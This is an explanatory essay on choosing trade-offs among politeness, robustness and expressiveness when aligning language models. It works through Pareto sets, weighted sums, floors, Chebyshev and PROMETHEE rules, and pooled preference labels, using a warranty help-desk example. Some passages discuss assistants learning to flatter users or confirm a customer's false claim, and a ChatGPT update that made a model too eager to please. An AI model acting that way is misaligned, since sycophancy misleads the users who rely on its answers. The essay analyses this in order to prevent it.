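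Ba and colleagues also compute a separate front for each prompt, because the highest achievable scores differ between prompts. This seems sensible for text too. If the warranty did cover the cracked screen, one reply might well be best on all three qualities, and the set for that prompt would contain only that reply.

Small scoring errors can also change the set. If a second judge gave E a 6 for robustness instead of a 5, C would no longer dominate it. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes one remedy, which is to accept a smaller set if, for every available option, it contains one that is at most ε worse on any objective. If ε is one point, A, B and D are enough here. D is only a point below C on politeness and robustness, so a developer who doesn't trust one-point differences could drop C without losing much.

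### Why no weighted sum ranks C first

The usual way to choose from the set is a weighted sum. Give politeness, robustness and expressiveness weights that are zero or more and add up to 1, and write **w** for the list of weights. C scores 5 on everything, so its weighted sum is 5 whatever the weights. The midpoint between A's score vector (9, 3, 6) and B's (3, 9, 6) is (6, 6, 6), so

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathbf{w}\cdot s(A) + \mathbf{w}\cdot s(B)\big] = \mathbf{w}\cdot(6,6,6) = 6 > 5 = \mathbf{w}\cdot s(C).$$

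If two numbers average 6, at least one of them is 6 or more. So whatever the weights, at least one of A and B beats C, even though neither dominates it.

A member of the Pareto set is supported if some choice of weights ranks it first, and unsupported otherwise. A, B and D are supported, but C is not. A wins when politeness matters most, and B wins when robustness does. D wins with weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, where it scores 7.0 against 6.0 for A and B. Ranking by a weighted sum is like lowering a flat sheet onto the scores and picking the first point it touches. The weights set the tilt of the sheet, and C sits in a dent that the sheet can't reach at any tilt.

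People can still prefer an unsupported option. The survey gives the example of a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with smaller amounts of both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, yet it may hold so little of each mineral that no pair of prices makes it the most valuable. A weighted sum can't express this preference, even though it isn't irrational.

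If every weight in a weighted sum is above zero, the winner always belongs to the Pareto set, a classical result that *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) uses. This is because a response that dominated the winner would match or beat it on every term and beat it on at least one, so it would have a higher total. The guarantee no longer holds if a weight is zero. For example, if we remove D from the set and put all the weight on expressiveness, A, B and F tie for first place at 6, although A dominates F.

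The guarantee covers only the top-ranked response. With equal weights, F averages 5.33 and C averages 5, so the sum ranks F, a dominated response, above C, a member of the Pareto set. This matters if a developer trains on the whole ranking and not just the top response.

### Do weighted sums fail for language models?

Some researchers conclude that weighted sums are the wrong tool for training language models. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that fixed weights "provably" fail to capture fronts with dents. They consider this especially serious for language models, because a model's scores depend so irregularly on its parameters.

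The proof about C concerns choosing a single response, but a policy can divide its probability among several. A policy that answers the phone customer with A half the time and B half the time has average scores of (6, 6, 6), which beat C's on every quality. Once policies may randomise, the policy that always answers C is no longer on the front of average scores, so it is not a flaw in a weighted sum that it never selects that policy.

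Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that the average scores of all randomised policies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents, so every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the scores with positive weights. If policies must be deterministic, always making the same choice in the same situation, the set of scores can have dents, and weighted sums can miss Pareto-optimal policies. Lu and colleagues cite the 2014 survey to support their claim, but the survey also limits the problem to deterministic policies.

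Even without randomness, a policy can sometimes get around a dent by varying its choices. The survey adapts an example from 1982 in which three actions yield rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Alternating between the first two actions earns more of both rewards than repeating the third, as long as each step counts for more than half as much as the one before. An assistant with sampling switched off could do something similar by sending A to customers with odd order numbers and B to the rest.

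For language models, Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) prove in *Panacea* that a weighted sum can recover the whole front if the model can represent every probability distribution over responses and training reaches the maximum for each set of weights. They call these assumptions easy to satisfy, which seems optimistic because no one can check that training a large network has reached the true maximum. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point about a related theorem on steering average scores into a target region. The theorem requires a convex target and exact best responses, whereas developers train a non-convex network with approximate estimates of value.

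The irregularity that concerns Lu and colleagues is real. It makes the best policy hard to find, but that policy can still be the maximum of a weighted sum. Their own results fit this reading. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems for accuracy, brevity and clarity. In the setting that favoured accuracy, adjusting the reward during training gave higher average accuracy than fixed weights (85.0% against 83.2%), shorter answers (619 tokens against 701) and greater clarity (97.0% against 96.2%). A policy that is worse than another on every objective can't maximise a weighted sum with positive weights, so the fixed-weight run apparently hadn't maximised its own weighted sum, at least judging by these averages.

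Weighted sums have another weakness, which randomising doesn't fix. With weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, responses A, B and D all score exactly 6, and so does every mixture of them, so training doesn't favour an even mixture over giving A every time. If a hundredth of the weight moves from robustness to politeness, A leads with 6.06 while B drops to 5.94, and the best policy is to give A every time. Qiu and colleagues show that this happens wherever part of the front is flat. All the policies on that part are optimal under the same weights, so a developer can't use the weights to select among them. Qiu and colleagues recommend scoring a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from the best achievable values, which can distinguish these policies.

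In practice, the penalty for moving away from the reference model breaks such ties. Suppose the reference model gives the six responses equal probability, and training maximises this weighted sum minus the penalty, with β = 1. The exact solution behind DPO then gives a policy that produces A, B and D 25% of the time each, F 14%, C 9% and E 3%. This policy randomises, but not as a developer would choose, since it produces the dominated F more often than C.

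### Averages over users and what each user receives

The coin flip between A and B improves on C only on average. Half of customers get A, which scores 3 for robustness, and half get B, which scores 3 for politeness. Two people with the same cracked screen could also be told different things about the same warranty. Always sending C gives every customer a 5 on every quality. A seventh response that scored (6, 6, 6) would have the same averages as the coin flip without its low scores.

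Research on multi-objective reinforcement learning distinguishes two criteria for this purpose. Let *u* be a utility function, a rule that turns a score vector into one number. The scalarised expected return averages the scores first and then applies the rule. The expected scalarised return applies the rule to each outcome and then averages the results:

$$u\big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[s(y)]\big) \quad\text{versus}\quad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[u(s(y))\big].$$

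As Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, explain, the two agree whenever *u* is a weighted sum. With other rules they can come apart. Suppose a developer cares about a reply's weakest quality, so that *u* is the lowest of the three scores:

| Policy | Lowest of the average scores | Average of the lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Always C | 5 | 5 |
| A or B on a coin flip | 6 | 3 |

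If the averaging comes first, changing the rule won't make C the best choice. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, for any rule that rewards improvement on each objective, the best policy is Pareto-optimal on average and mixes no more deterministic policies than there are objectives. The coin flip beats C on all three averages, so no such rule would choose C every time. A developer who wants C must use a rule that applies to individual responses before averaging, as some of the rules for choosing a compromise do.

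The right criterion depends on who bears the outcome. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a company that edits many videos a day and cares about its average power use, throughput and delay. A patient, by contrast, undergoes a treatment once. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) notes that each patient cares about their own result, not the overall average. The survey adds that deciding a patient's treatment by coin toss may be inappropriate.

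*Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) repeats the survey's advice to average first when the policy will run many times and its returns accumulate. A help desk meets the first condition, since it answers thousands of people. Returns accumulate for the company, which pays for every phone customers send in needlessly, but not for the customers, since a gentle reply to one doesn't make a blunt reply to another any kinder. Averaging first therefore suits the company's costs, while politeness and robustness towards a particular person need to be judged in each reply. According to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), averaging first is the more common choice in the field.

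*Projection Optimization* (2025) describes two criteria for training language models on multiple objectives. One combines the rewards of each response, possibly with a non-linear formula. The other measures how far a policy's expected rewards lie from a target region. The two criteria can lead to different policies.

In conversations, harm can also build up over several replies. Mertens and colleagues illustrate this with three workers who handle toxic substances. The most skilled worker, assigned to the most toxic task, takes in a dose of about 17.5 a day. The daily harm curve is steepest at 25, so any single day looks fairly safe. But over 30 days the total is 525, well past 400, where the monthly curve is steepest. Checking only single days misses this buildup, while checking only monthly totals can miss one very bad day. Mertens and colleagues argue that some problems require considering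 several timescales at once, and that existing methods handle only one.

In a conversation, one "usually" softens a refusal, but ten in a row may leave the customer not knowing whether the warranty applies. A developer might need to judge each reply, the whole conversation and the average across customers.

### Distributional Pareto-optimality

Dominance can account for what each user receives if it is based on the full range of outcomes rather than average scores. One policy stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given standard, and more likely to reach some. A policy is distributionally Pareto-optimal if no other policy stochastically dominates it. The coin flip doesn't dominate C in this sense, because C always reaches 5 for politeness and the coin flip does so only half the time.

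No mixture of the six responses stochastically dominates C. A mixture that did would have a higher expected utility than C under every utility function that increases with each score. One such function is the lowest of a response's three scores plus 1% of their average. It gives C 5.05, D 4.06, A and B 3.06 each, and E and F less. A mixture's expected utility is an average of these numbers, so it can't exceed 5.05. C is therefore on the distributional front, even though it falls below the front of average scores.

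*UC-MOA* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models. It uses a library of utility functions, each a small neural network whose output never falls when a score rises. Training makes these functions differ so that they represent different tastes. Each function also includes a small share of the average score, again 1%, which makes it strictly increasing. For each training response, the method finds the utility function that ranks it highest relative to other responses and adds that function's number to the prompt. The model learns to write the response that goes with the number. A user can later state weights or rate a few examples, and the system picks the matching number.

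The paper's theorem states that the resulting policies are distributionally Pareto-optimal if the model's policy for each number already maximises the corresponding expected utility. That assumption is most of what one would want to prove. Imitating responses that rank well under a utility function doesn't guarantee the best possible policy for it, so the theorem gives little reason to expect that training will produce Pareto-optimal policies.

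The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. In a user study, twelve volunteers compared its replies with those of an earlier method on five prompts and chose the reply that better combined humour and helpfulness. The new method won 46 of the 60 votes. Cheng, Cai and colleagues report that a result this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times, but their test treats the votes as independent. Because the votes cover only five prompts, they are closer to five observations than to sixty, so the result is no more than encouraging. Training took 11.3 GPU-hours on the assistant task, compared with 726.5 for a standard multi-objective version of RLHF.

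Neither result tests the claim about the distribution of the model's replies. The raters saw only single replies, and the paper's Pareto fronts plot average rewards, on which a coin flip between A and B would look better than C.

### Measuring a front with one number

A common measure for comparing sets of trade-offs is hypervolume, the size of the region of score space that a set dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. With two qualities, the region is an area. For politeness and robustness alone, with the reference point at the origin, response A covers a rectangle of 9 × 3 = 27 and response B covers one of 3 × 9 = 27. The rectangles overlap in a square of 3 × 3 = 9, so together they cover 27 + 27 − 9 = 45.

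C covers a 5 × 5 square. Most of it lies inside the other two rectangles, so C adds only the small square between 3 and 5 on each axis, which has an area of 4 and raises the total to 49. D, E and F add nothing, because another response dominates each of them on these two qualities. C therefore earns some credit under this measure, although no weighted sum would rank it first.

How much credit a response gets depends on the reference point. If we move the point to (3, 3) because no one cares about scores below 3, A and B cover no area, since each has a 3 on one side. C still covers an area of 4, so although the responses haven't changed, C's share of the total rises from about a twelfth to all of it.

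A single number also doesn't show which trade-offs are available. One response that scored 9 for politeness and 5 for robustness would cover an area of 45, the same as A and B together, but a developer who had only that response couldn't offer anything as firm as B.

For a help desk, the most serious omission again comes from using averages. If researchers plot policies by their average scores, the coin flip between A and B appears at (6, 6) and raises the total area from 45 to 54, a larger gain than C provides. Including every possible bias of the coin raises it to 63, although every customer still receives a reply that was already available. Ba and colleagues warn that averages can look good while some outputs get worse on every reward. They count the outputs that improve on every reward and also those that get worse on every reward, which an average or a hypervolume built from averages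 wouldn't reveal.

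## How a trade-off is chosen for a scenario

A developer should choose from the Pareto set based on the scenario, which is the setting where people will use the assistant. Developers of a help desk, a comedy app and a consumer-advice line could rank the six phone responses in three different orders even if they agreed on every score. Each needs a rule for turning the three scores into a ranking, and the type of rule can matter more than the exact numbers in it.

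| Scenario | Rule (weights for politeness, robustness, expressiveness) | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Help desk | Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | A 6.9, F 6.0, B 5.1, C 5.0, D 4.5, E 4.2 |
| Comedy app | Weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 | D 7.5, B 6.3, A 5.7, F 5.4, C 5.0, E 3.5 |
| Consumer-advice line | Robustness floor of 5; rank what passes by politeness and the rest by robustness | C, E, B, D, A, F |

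### Weights

The help desk and the comedy app both use a weighted sum,

$$u(y) = w_P\, s_P(y) + w_R\, s_R(y) + w_E\, s_E(y),$$

so the help desk's total for A is 0.6 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 6 = 6.9. Weights are exchange rates. These ones make a point of politeness worth two points of robustness. A leads B by six points on politeness and trails by six on robustness, so it finishes 1.8 ahead.

These weights give the top two places to A and F, the replies that encourage the customer's false claim. An assistant trained on this ranking would learn to give in to false claims. B overtakes A only if robustness has the larger weight. A manager who hasn't seen the six replies has no obvious reason to ask for that, since customers expect courtesy from a help desk and 0.3 seems a decent share for robustness.

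The comedy app's ranking is easier to defend. D's "who knows?" leaves some doubt about the warranty, but someone using a comedy app presumably isn't deciding whether to send a phone by post. E is accurate but dull, so it ranks last.

A weighted sum also assumes that the qualities contribute separately. Corrente, Figueira and Greco (2013), in *The SMAA-PROMETHEE methods*, use sports cars to show how this assumption can fail. Fast cars usually accelerate well, so a buyer who gives full weight to both top speed and acceleration partly counts the same merit twice. Response A could similarly get credit twice for "what a rotten thing to happen!" if the politeness classifier and the expressiveness judge both reward it.

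### Floors and priority order

A floor removes responses before the comparison starts. In general form, the rule is

$$\max_y\; u(y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad s_k(y) \ge f_k \text{ for each quality } k \text{ with a floor } f_k.$$

If the help desk keeps its weights but adds a robustness floor of 5, A, D and F are excluded, and B ranks first with 5.1, followed by C with 5.0. The assistant no longer encourages the false claim, but the top response is now B, the rude joke about gravity. Adding a politeness floor of 4 would also exclude B and put C first. With both floors at 6, no response passes, so a developer who uses floors needs a plan for that case, such as sampling more responses or relaxing the floors in a fixed order.

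Maximising one score can also produce ties. Suppose a developer wants the most expressive reply with a politeness of at least 8. A and F both qualify and both score 6 for expressiveness, although A dominates F. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026), a paper on a chat interface for planning problems such as courier schedules, describes the standard remedy, which is to add a tiny multiple of the other scores to the one being maximised. This breaks the tie in favour of A.

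Priority order, also called lexicographic order, is a stricter method that compares responses on the most important quality and uses the next one only to break ties. With robustness first and politeness second, the order is B, C, E, D, A, F, and politeness affects only the order of C and E. If the judges gave scores to two decimal places, ties would be rare, so the lower priorities would rarely affect the ranking.

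The consumer-advice line combines a floor with priorities. It gives each response a pair of numbers,

$$\text{key}(y) = \begin{cases} (1,\; s_P(y)) & \text{if } s_R(y) \ge 5,\\ (0,\; s_R(y)) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and compares the first numbers, then the second. This puts A and F at the bottom, which is sensible for a service that tells people their rights. Elsewhere the rule is crude. E beats B by one point of politeness, although B is four points more robust and three points more expressive, because robustness counts for nothing once a response has passed the floor. If the line raised its floor to 6, B would jump from third place to first. If a second judge gave C a 4 for robustness instead of a 5, C would fall from first to joint third.

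Still, there is a decent argument for ignoring differences in score above a minimum. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, in which people pursue one main goal and ask only that the others be good enough. As evidence, it sorts responses from a 7-billion-parameter model into bins by harmlessness score, on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the responses scoring −12 or higher to be harmless. Above that level, higher scores added little safety, at least by GPT-4's judgments.

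The same work then tests SITAlign, a method that steers a model while it writes, without retraining it. SITAlign maximised helpfulness subject to a floor on harmlessness, and was compared with a method that maximises a weighted combination of the two. GPT-4 rated SITAlign's responses as good as or better than the weighted method's on helpfulness more often, by a margin of 22.3%. With a floor on humour instead, the margin was about 10%. But the weighted method scored higher on harmlessness and on humour. Because the two methods made different trade-offs, the comparison doesn't establish that floors work better than weights. The weighted method might have done as well with more weight on helpfulness.

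### Floors that hold only on average

That possibility is more than a guess, because SITAlign itself turns floors into weights. Applied to whole responses, with politeness as the main goal and a floor on robustness, its solution has the form

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{s_P(y) + \lambda\, s_R(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The multiplier λ is the weight on robustness. It is zero if the policy exceeds the floor, and otherwise just large enough to bring the policy up to it. The floor applies to the policy's expected score, so individual replies can score below it.

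The difference is large in the phone example. With equal reference probabilities and β = 1, as before, and no floor, the policy strongly favours A and F, and its average robustness is 2.8. Raising the average to 5 requires a λ of about 0.92. The policy then sends A 52% of the time and B 32%, so it meets the floor even though 60% of its replies score below 5 for robustness. If the aim is that no customer hears a false claim confirmed, the developer has to apply the floor to each reply and discard those that fail.

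One practical advantage of average targets is that people can state them more easily than weights. The MAP method, for example, turns target levels for several values into weights. In the phone example, raising the target from 5 to 7 moves the weight λ only from 0.92 to 1.16. An operator can have an opinion about whether robustness should average 5 or 7, but would have trouble guessing that such a small change in weight makes that difference.

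The calculation can require little computation. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) reduces a safety limit to a single multiplier, which it estimates on a small calibration set and uses to rerank sampled responses. This limit also applies to the expected cost rather than to each response.

Researchers choose the target by judgement rather than calculation. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), which applies a limit on harm during training, reports that a looser limit made the model more helpful and less harmless. The researchers chose a limit of 1.495 because they considered the resulting trade-off good. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* suggests estimating a threshold from GPT-4's verdicts and refining it with human feedback if available.

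### The Chebyshev rule

Some scenarios have no leading quality, and the developer mainly wants to avoid a reply that is awful in any respect. The Chebyshev rule picks the response whose largest shortfall from the ideal is smallest:

$$\min_y\; \max_k\; w_k\,\big(10 - s_k(y)\big).$$

With all weights equal to 1, the largest shortfall is 5 for C, 6 for D, 7 for A, B and E, and 8 for F. C therefore wins, although no choice of weights would make it win under a weighted sum. Like the earlier lowest-score rule, this rule works only if the developer applies it to each response before averaging.

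The rule is pessimistic because it compares replies only by their worst scores. E ties with A and B, although A and B each have six more points in total. Ceyhan gives a version that adds a small multiple of the total, which would put A and B ahead of E. The rule also doesn't correct for bad weights. With the help desk's weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the largest weighted shortfall is 2.1 for A, 2.4 for F and 3.0 for C, so A and F, the two replies that encourage the false claim, lead again.

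Ceyhan's version measures distance from a reference point, the levels a decision maker hopes to reach, which need not be 10 for everything. A help desk that hoped for 5, 8 and 5 would choose B, which misses by at most 2 points, while C and E miss by up to 3, D by up to 4, A by up to 5 and F by up to 6. Asking for these levels seems more natural than asking for weights, and this help desk gets a truthful reply without having to know how to weigh a point of robustness against the other scores.

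### Ignoring differences too small to trust

All these rules can turn on a single point, while two judges may easily differ by more than that. PROMETHEE, a family of methods from general decision analysis, offers a way to discount small differences. It was not designed for language models, but its inputs are just scores. For each quality, the user sets an indifference threshold *q*, the largest difference that doesn't matter, and a preference threshold *p*, the smallest difference that counts in full. As Corrente and colleagues define it, if response *a* leads response *b* by *d* points, the strength of the preference for *a* on that quality is

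$$P(a,b) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } d \le q,\\ \dfrac{d-q}{p-q} & \text{if } q < d < p,\\ 1 & \text{if } d \ge p.\end{cases}$$

The typical scoring error is a natural choice for *q*. Suppose that error is one point and a three-point lead counts in full. E's one-point lead over B on politeness then counts for nothing, while B's leads on robustness and expressiveness both count in full. This removes the consumer-advice line's odd preference for E.

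PROMETHEE multiplies each strength by the quality's weight and adds the results. In the help desk scenario, B beat C by 5.1 to 5.0 after the floor. C's two-point lead on politeness has a strength of 0.5, which is multiplied by politeness's weight of 0.6 to give 0.3. B's four-point lead on robustness has a strength of 1, which is multiplied by robustness's weight of 0.3 to give 0.3 as well. B's one-point lead on expressiveness has a strength of 0 and adds nothing. B and C therefore tie exactly, which seems a fairer description of the evidence than a win by a tenth of a point.

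If the consumer-advice rule treated politeness scores within one point as tied and used robustness as the tie-breaker, the comparisons could form a cycle, leaving no best response. For example, if E scored 6 for robustness, E would beat C because their politeness scores are within a point and E is more robust. B would beat E for the same reason, and C would beat B because it leads by two points on politeness.

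PROMETHEE II, the version that produces a complete ranking, avoids such circles by averaging each response's wins minus its losses against all the others. However, the order of two responses can then depend on a third. Under the help desk's weights, B and C tie when compared directly. When E is included, B averages 0.2 and C averages 0.025 because B beats E by a wider margin, even though C dominates E. Thresholds can also make a response tie with one it dominates. A dominates F by a point on two qualities, but under these thresholds the two tie in a direct comparison.

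### Where the numbers come from

Someone still has to supply the weights, floors and thresholds. Corrente and colleagues distinguish between asking people for exact values and inferring the values from how people compare a few example options. Comparisons take less effort but rarely determine a unique set of weights, so Corrente and colleagues recommend examining every set that fits the answers and recording how often each option reaches each rank.

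If the phone responses are ranked by a weighted sum and every set of weights is equally likely, simple geometry shows that A and B each come first for about 39% of the sets and D for the other 22%. Suppose the help desk then says only that robustness matters more than politeness, without giving any numbers. This rules out A, the reply that encourages the false claim. B comes first for about 78% of the remaining sets of weights, and D for the rest.

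Developers can also choose a trade-off by asking the people the assistant will serve. For *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) surveyed 335 people who had experienced a mental health disorder in the previous two years. The participants rated five qualities of a therapist's reply: empathy, active listening, trust and rapport, support for self-motivated change, and respect for the patient's autonomy. Empathy was the top priority for 62.7% of them, but the average importance ratings all fell between 4.16 and 4.35 out of 5. Developers could therefore use the same survey to give empathy more than half of the total weight, based on first choices, or to give each quality about a fifth, based on the ratings.

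The researchers turned 150 patients' survey answers about their priorities into written personas. They then had GPT-5 play 100 of these personas and rank five responses to each of 2,379 posts from mental health forums. They also added a sixth criterion, safety, which wasn't in the survey, because they reasoned that clinical practice requires it whether or not patients ask for it.

Their first experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on empathy and safety, with weights of 0.5 each. GPT-5, playing the remaining 50 personas, compared its responses with those of six other models:

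| Training | Average win rate on empathy | Average win rate on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy alone | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| Empathy and safety, equal weights | 77.6% | 62.6% |

The balanced model scored 16 points lower on empathy and 15 points higher on safety. The researchers chose equal weights, but whether this trade-off is a good one depends on the setting.

In a second experiment, a model trained on all six criteria won 74.1% of comparisons on overall preference, compared with 56.9% for a model trained on safety and four general principles of good conversation, such as relevance and clarity. Criteria from the people concerned therefore did better than general ones, although the personas that judged the responses came from the same survey as those criteria. On safety, the two-criterion model had won 69.8% of comparisons against the original, untrained model, but the six-criterion model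 won only about 54%, an advantage that was not statistically significant.

Giving safety a weight in the objective can't guarantee that a model won't improve on patients' preferences at the expense of safety, although Beikzadeh and colleagues call safety a "hard constraint" and argue that including it in the objective prevents this. They acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that adding criteria spread the training pressure more thinly and that safety's advantage shrank. Adding a criterion such as active listening would not have weakened a minimum requirement for safety.

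Six licensed clinicians also compared the six-criterion model with the untrained one on 100 posts, without knowing which was which, and preferred the trained model on every criterion. But they often disagreed with one another. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.048 on overall preference and 0.184 on safety. GPT-5 chose the trained model every time, so it matched the clinicians' majority on overall preference only where they chose that model too, which was 70.3% of the cases where they weren't tied. If experts disagree this much about which reply is better, a developer can't expect to find one correct set of weights by asking more of them.

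### Requests in plain language

Most operators would rather describe what they want than fill in a formula. Ceyhan, at the food-delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, built ParetoChat to let them do this. A language model translates a request into weights, priorities or a reference point, ordinary optimisation software finds a solution, and the user responds to it in words. ParetoChat was used to assign orders to couriers, but translating requests into a trade-off is much the same problem when ranking responses.

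In one test on past data, with 449 orders and 284 couriers, the user asked for a solution that minimised delivery delay. ParetoChat used a weighted sum with a weight of 0.8 on delivery delay, which gave a total delay of 288 minutes. When the user asked it to go lower and find the minimum, it used the same weights and got the same answer. After a third request, it raised the weight to 0.9, which reduced the delay to 285 minutes. It gave delivery delay strict priority only when the user asked for the lexicographic method by name.

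The right rule didn't help this time. The delay stayed at 285 minutes and the delay in pickups rose from 4 minutes to 10, because the scheduling software doesn't guarantee the best solution. The inconsistent choice of rules should worry an operator more. A request to minimise pickup duration had produced a priority order in the same session, and in another city's session each of the two requests had produced the rule that the other produced here.

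Ceyhan also had a language model play the user, rating each solution by a hidden formula. With ParetoChat, the simulated user needed to look at five to seven solutions on average, compared with about nine to twenty-five with two established methods. When the hidden formula was not a weighted sum, ParetoChat's final choices were the worst of the three methods on every type of problem. Ceyhan tried more rounds of conversation on larger problems with weighted-sum preferences, and ParetoChat's results improved. People may not have the patience for more rounds, since they tire, change their minds as they see what is possible, and sometimes stop at the first tolerable option.

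A manager could run into the same trouble with the instruction "be as kind as you can, but don't encourage false claims". If the translator turns this into the help desk's weights, reply A wins. If it adds a robustness floor of 5 to those weights, B wins, and if it applies the floor and then ranks by politeness alone, C wins. Ceyhan's safeguard shows users the rule and its numbers so that they can correct them. For an assistant, showing the manager the winning reply would probably help more. Few managers will notice that a weight of 0.3 is too low, but most would notice that the assistant is inviting a customer to post a phone that won't be repaired for free.

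### Who may lower a floor

So far, the operator (the business that deploys the assistant) has chosen the trade-off. One objection is that operators may choose what pleases users over what serves them. Users tend to rate flattering replies higher and return to the assistants that produce them, and a help desk that tunes its weights on satisfaction scores will see these effects first. Customers who receive A may leave the chat happy and give it five stars, then find out about the warranty a week later, after the survey has closed.

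A common reply is that operators should not be able to lower some minimum standards. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, has roughly this structure. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy in the spec and every instruction a model receives has an authority level, which determines what happens when OpenAI, developers and users want different things. Developers and users can override most of the guidelines, but only within boundaries set by platform-level rules, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

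The Model Spec applies this arrangement to instructions, but it could also work with scores. Suppose the company supplying the model sets a robustness floor of 4, which operators may raise but not lower. A and F fail, so no help desk can train towards them, whatever its weights. D passes, so the comedy app keeps its first choice. A universal floor of 5 would exclude D, and the app would have to use B instead. The floor of 4 works here because it happens to separate A, which scores 3, from D, which scores 4. That gap is no larger than the scoring error assumed earlier, so in practice a supplier would need more reliable scores, or different floors for assistants that people rely on for facts and those they use for fun.

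Suppliers also profit when people enjoy the conversation, so having the supplier set a minimum standard protects users from a careless operator, such as a help desk, but not from the supplier itself. The ChatGPT update that made the model too eager to please came from OpenAI, not from an operator.

The therapy study suggests a better way to divide these decisions. Patients can say how much warmth they want, and a survey can turn their answers into weights. They are less able to notice a missed warning sign, so the minimum safety score should be set by people who are accountable for harm, such as clinicians. For a warranty, that might be a consumer regulator or the company's legal department. Whoever sets the minimum also needs to control how responses are scored, because an operator who tests robustness only on calm customers can pass an assistant that gives in as soon as someone gets upset,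 without lowering the minimum.

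## Turning the choice into ranking data

A developer who has settled on weights or floors for a scenario still has to turn them into training examples. The procedure has six steps:

1. Generate several varied responses to each prompt. Repeated samples from one model tend to resemble each other, so developers make the sampling more random, change the model's standing instructions or use several models.
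2. Score every response on politeness, robustness and expressiveness.
3. Remove unusable responses, such as those that break off mid-sentence or are in the wrong language. A response that merely falls below a floor can stay, but only as the loser in pairs with responses that pass.
4. Rank the remaining responses by the scenario's rule.
5. Drop pairs that are too close to call.
6. Store the remaining pairs, or the full ranking, with the scenario's name and the score vectors.

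Suppose the help desk and the comedy app each keep a pair only if the two responses' weighted sums differ by at least half a point. The help desk then drops B against C (5.1 to 5.0) and D against E (4.5 to 4.2), which leaves 13 of the 15 possible pairs. The comedy app drops A against F and F against C.

Dropping the pair A and F may be a mistake, because A dominates F. If the developer trusts one-point differences in the scores, the pair is worth keeping no matter how close the totals are.

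Storing the score vectors takes very little space and makes mistakes easier to fix. If the help desk later adds a robustness floor, the developer can recompute every label without scoring the responses again.

### Fifteen pairs and three scenarios

Dominance determines the label for two of the 15 pairs, A over F and C over E. The labels for the other 13 depend on the scenario. Seven of these have the same label for the help desk and the comedy app, and six have different labels: A–B, A–D, B–D, B–F, C–D and D–F. When the consumer-advice line is included, only the two pairs determined by dominance have the same label in all three scenarios.

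Some of the disagreement arises because there is no shared minimum standard. If the supplier sets a robustness floor of 4, A and F must rank below every response that passes, and the help desk and the comedy app then disagree on only two pairs, B–D and C–D. Applying shared floors before the scenario rules therefore leaves fewer disagreements to resolve later.

### What a model learns from pooled labels

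If a developer throws the help desk's and the comedy app's pairs into one dataset without scenario labels, the training data will contain both "B is better than D" and "D is better than B" for the same prompt. Suppose a fraction *p* of the labels prefer B, and write *m* for B's lead over D in the reward model's scores. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to this pair means minimising

$$-p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-m),$$

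which is smallest when σ(m) = p, or m = log(p/(1−p)). With equal numbers of labels from each scenario, *m* is zero and the reward model treats B and D as equally good, which is wrong for both scenarios. If the help desk supplies 80% of the labels, B leads by 1.39 points. That looks like a firm preference, but it only reflects how much data each scenario contributed.

With more than two responses, every score depends on all the comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when something that affected the labels, such as the scenario, is missing from the model's input. They prove that a Bradley-Terry fit then orders responses by their average win rate, assuming unlimited data, uniformly sampled pairs and a sufficiently flexible model. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. For the phone responses,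 with equal data from the two scenarios, it gives this order:

| Response | Help desk wins (of 5) | Comedy app wins (of 5) | Pooled win rate | Average of the two weighted sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 80% | 6.30 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 70% | 5.70 |
| D | 1 | 5 | 60% | 6.00 |
| F | 4 | 2 | 60% | 5.70 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 30% | 5.00 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0% | 3.85 |

D, which ranks first for the comedy app, ties with F, the reply that nearly confirms the false claim. This is partly because a ranking discards the size of each difference. D beats B by 1.2 points in the comedy app and loses to B by only 0.6 at the help desk, but the win and the loss count equally. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting numerical scores by least squares would instead recover the average across contexts, which puts D second.

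A ranking also discards the reason for the order. In nine of the help desk's 15 pairs, the preferred response is the less robust one. The labels don't show this, but a developer who kept the score vectors can find those pairs with a simple search and reconsider the rule.

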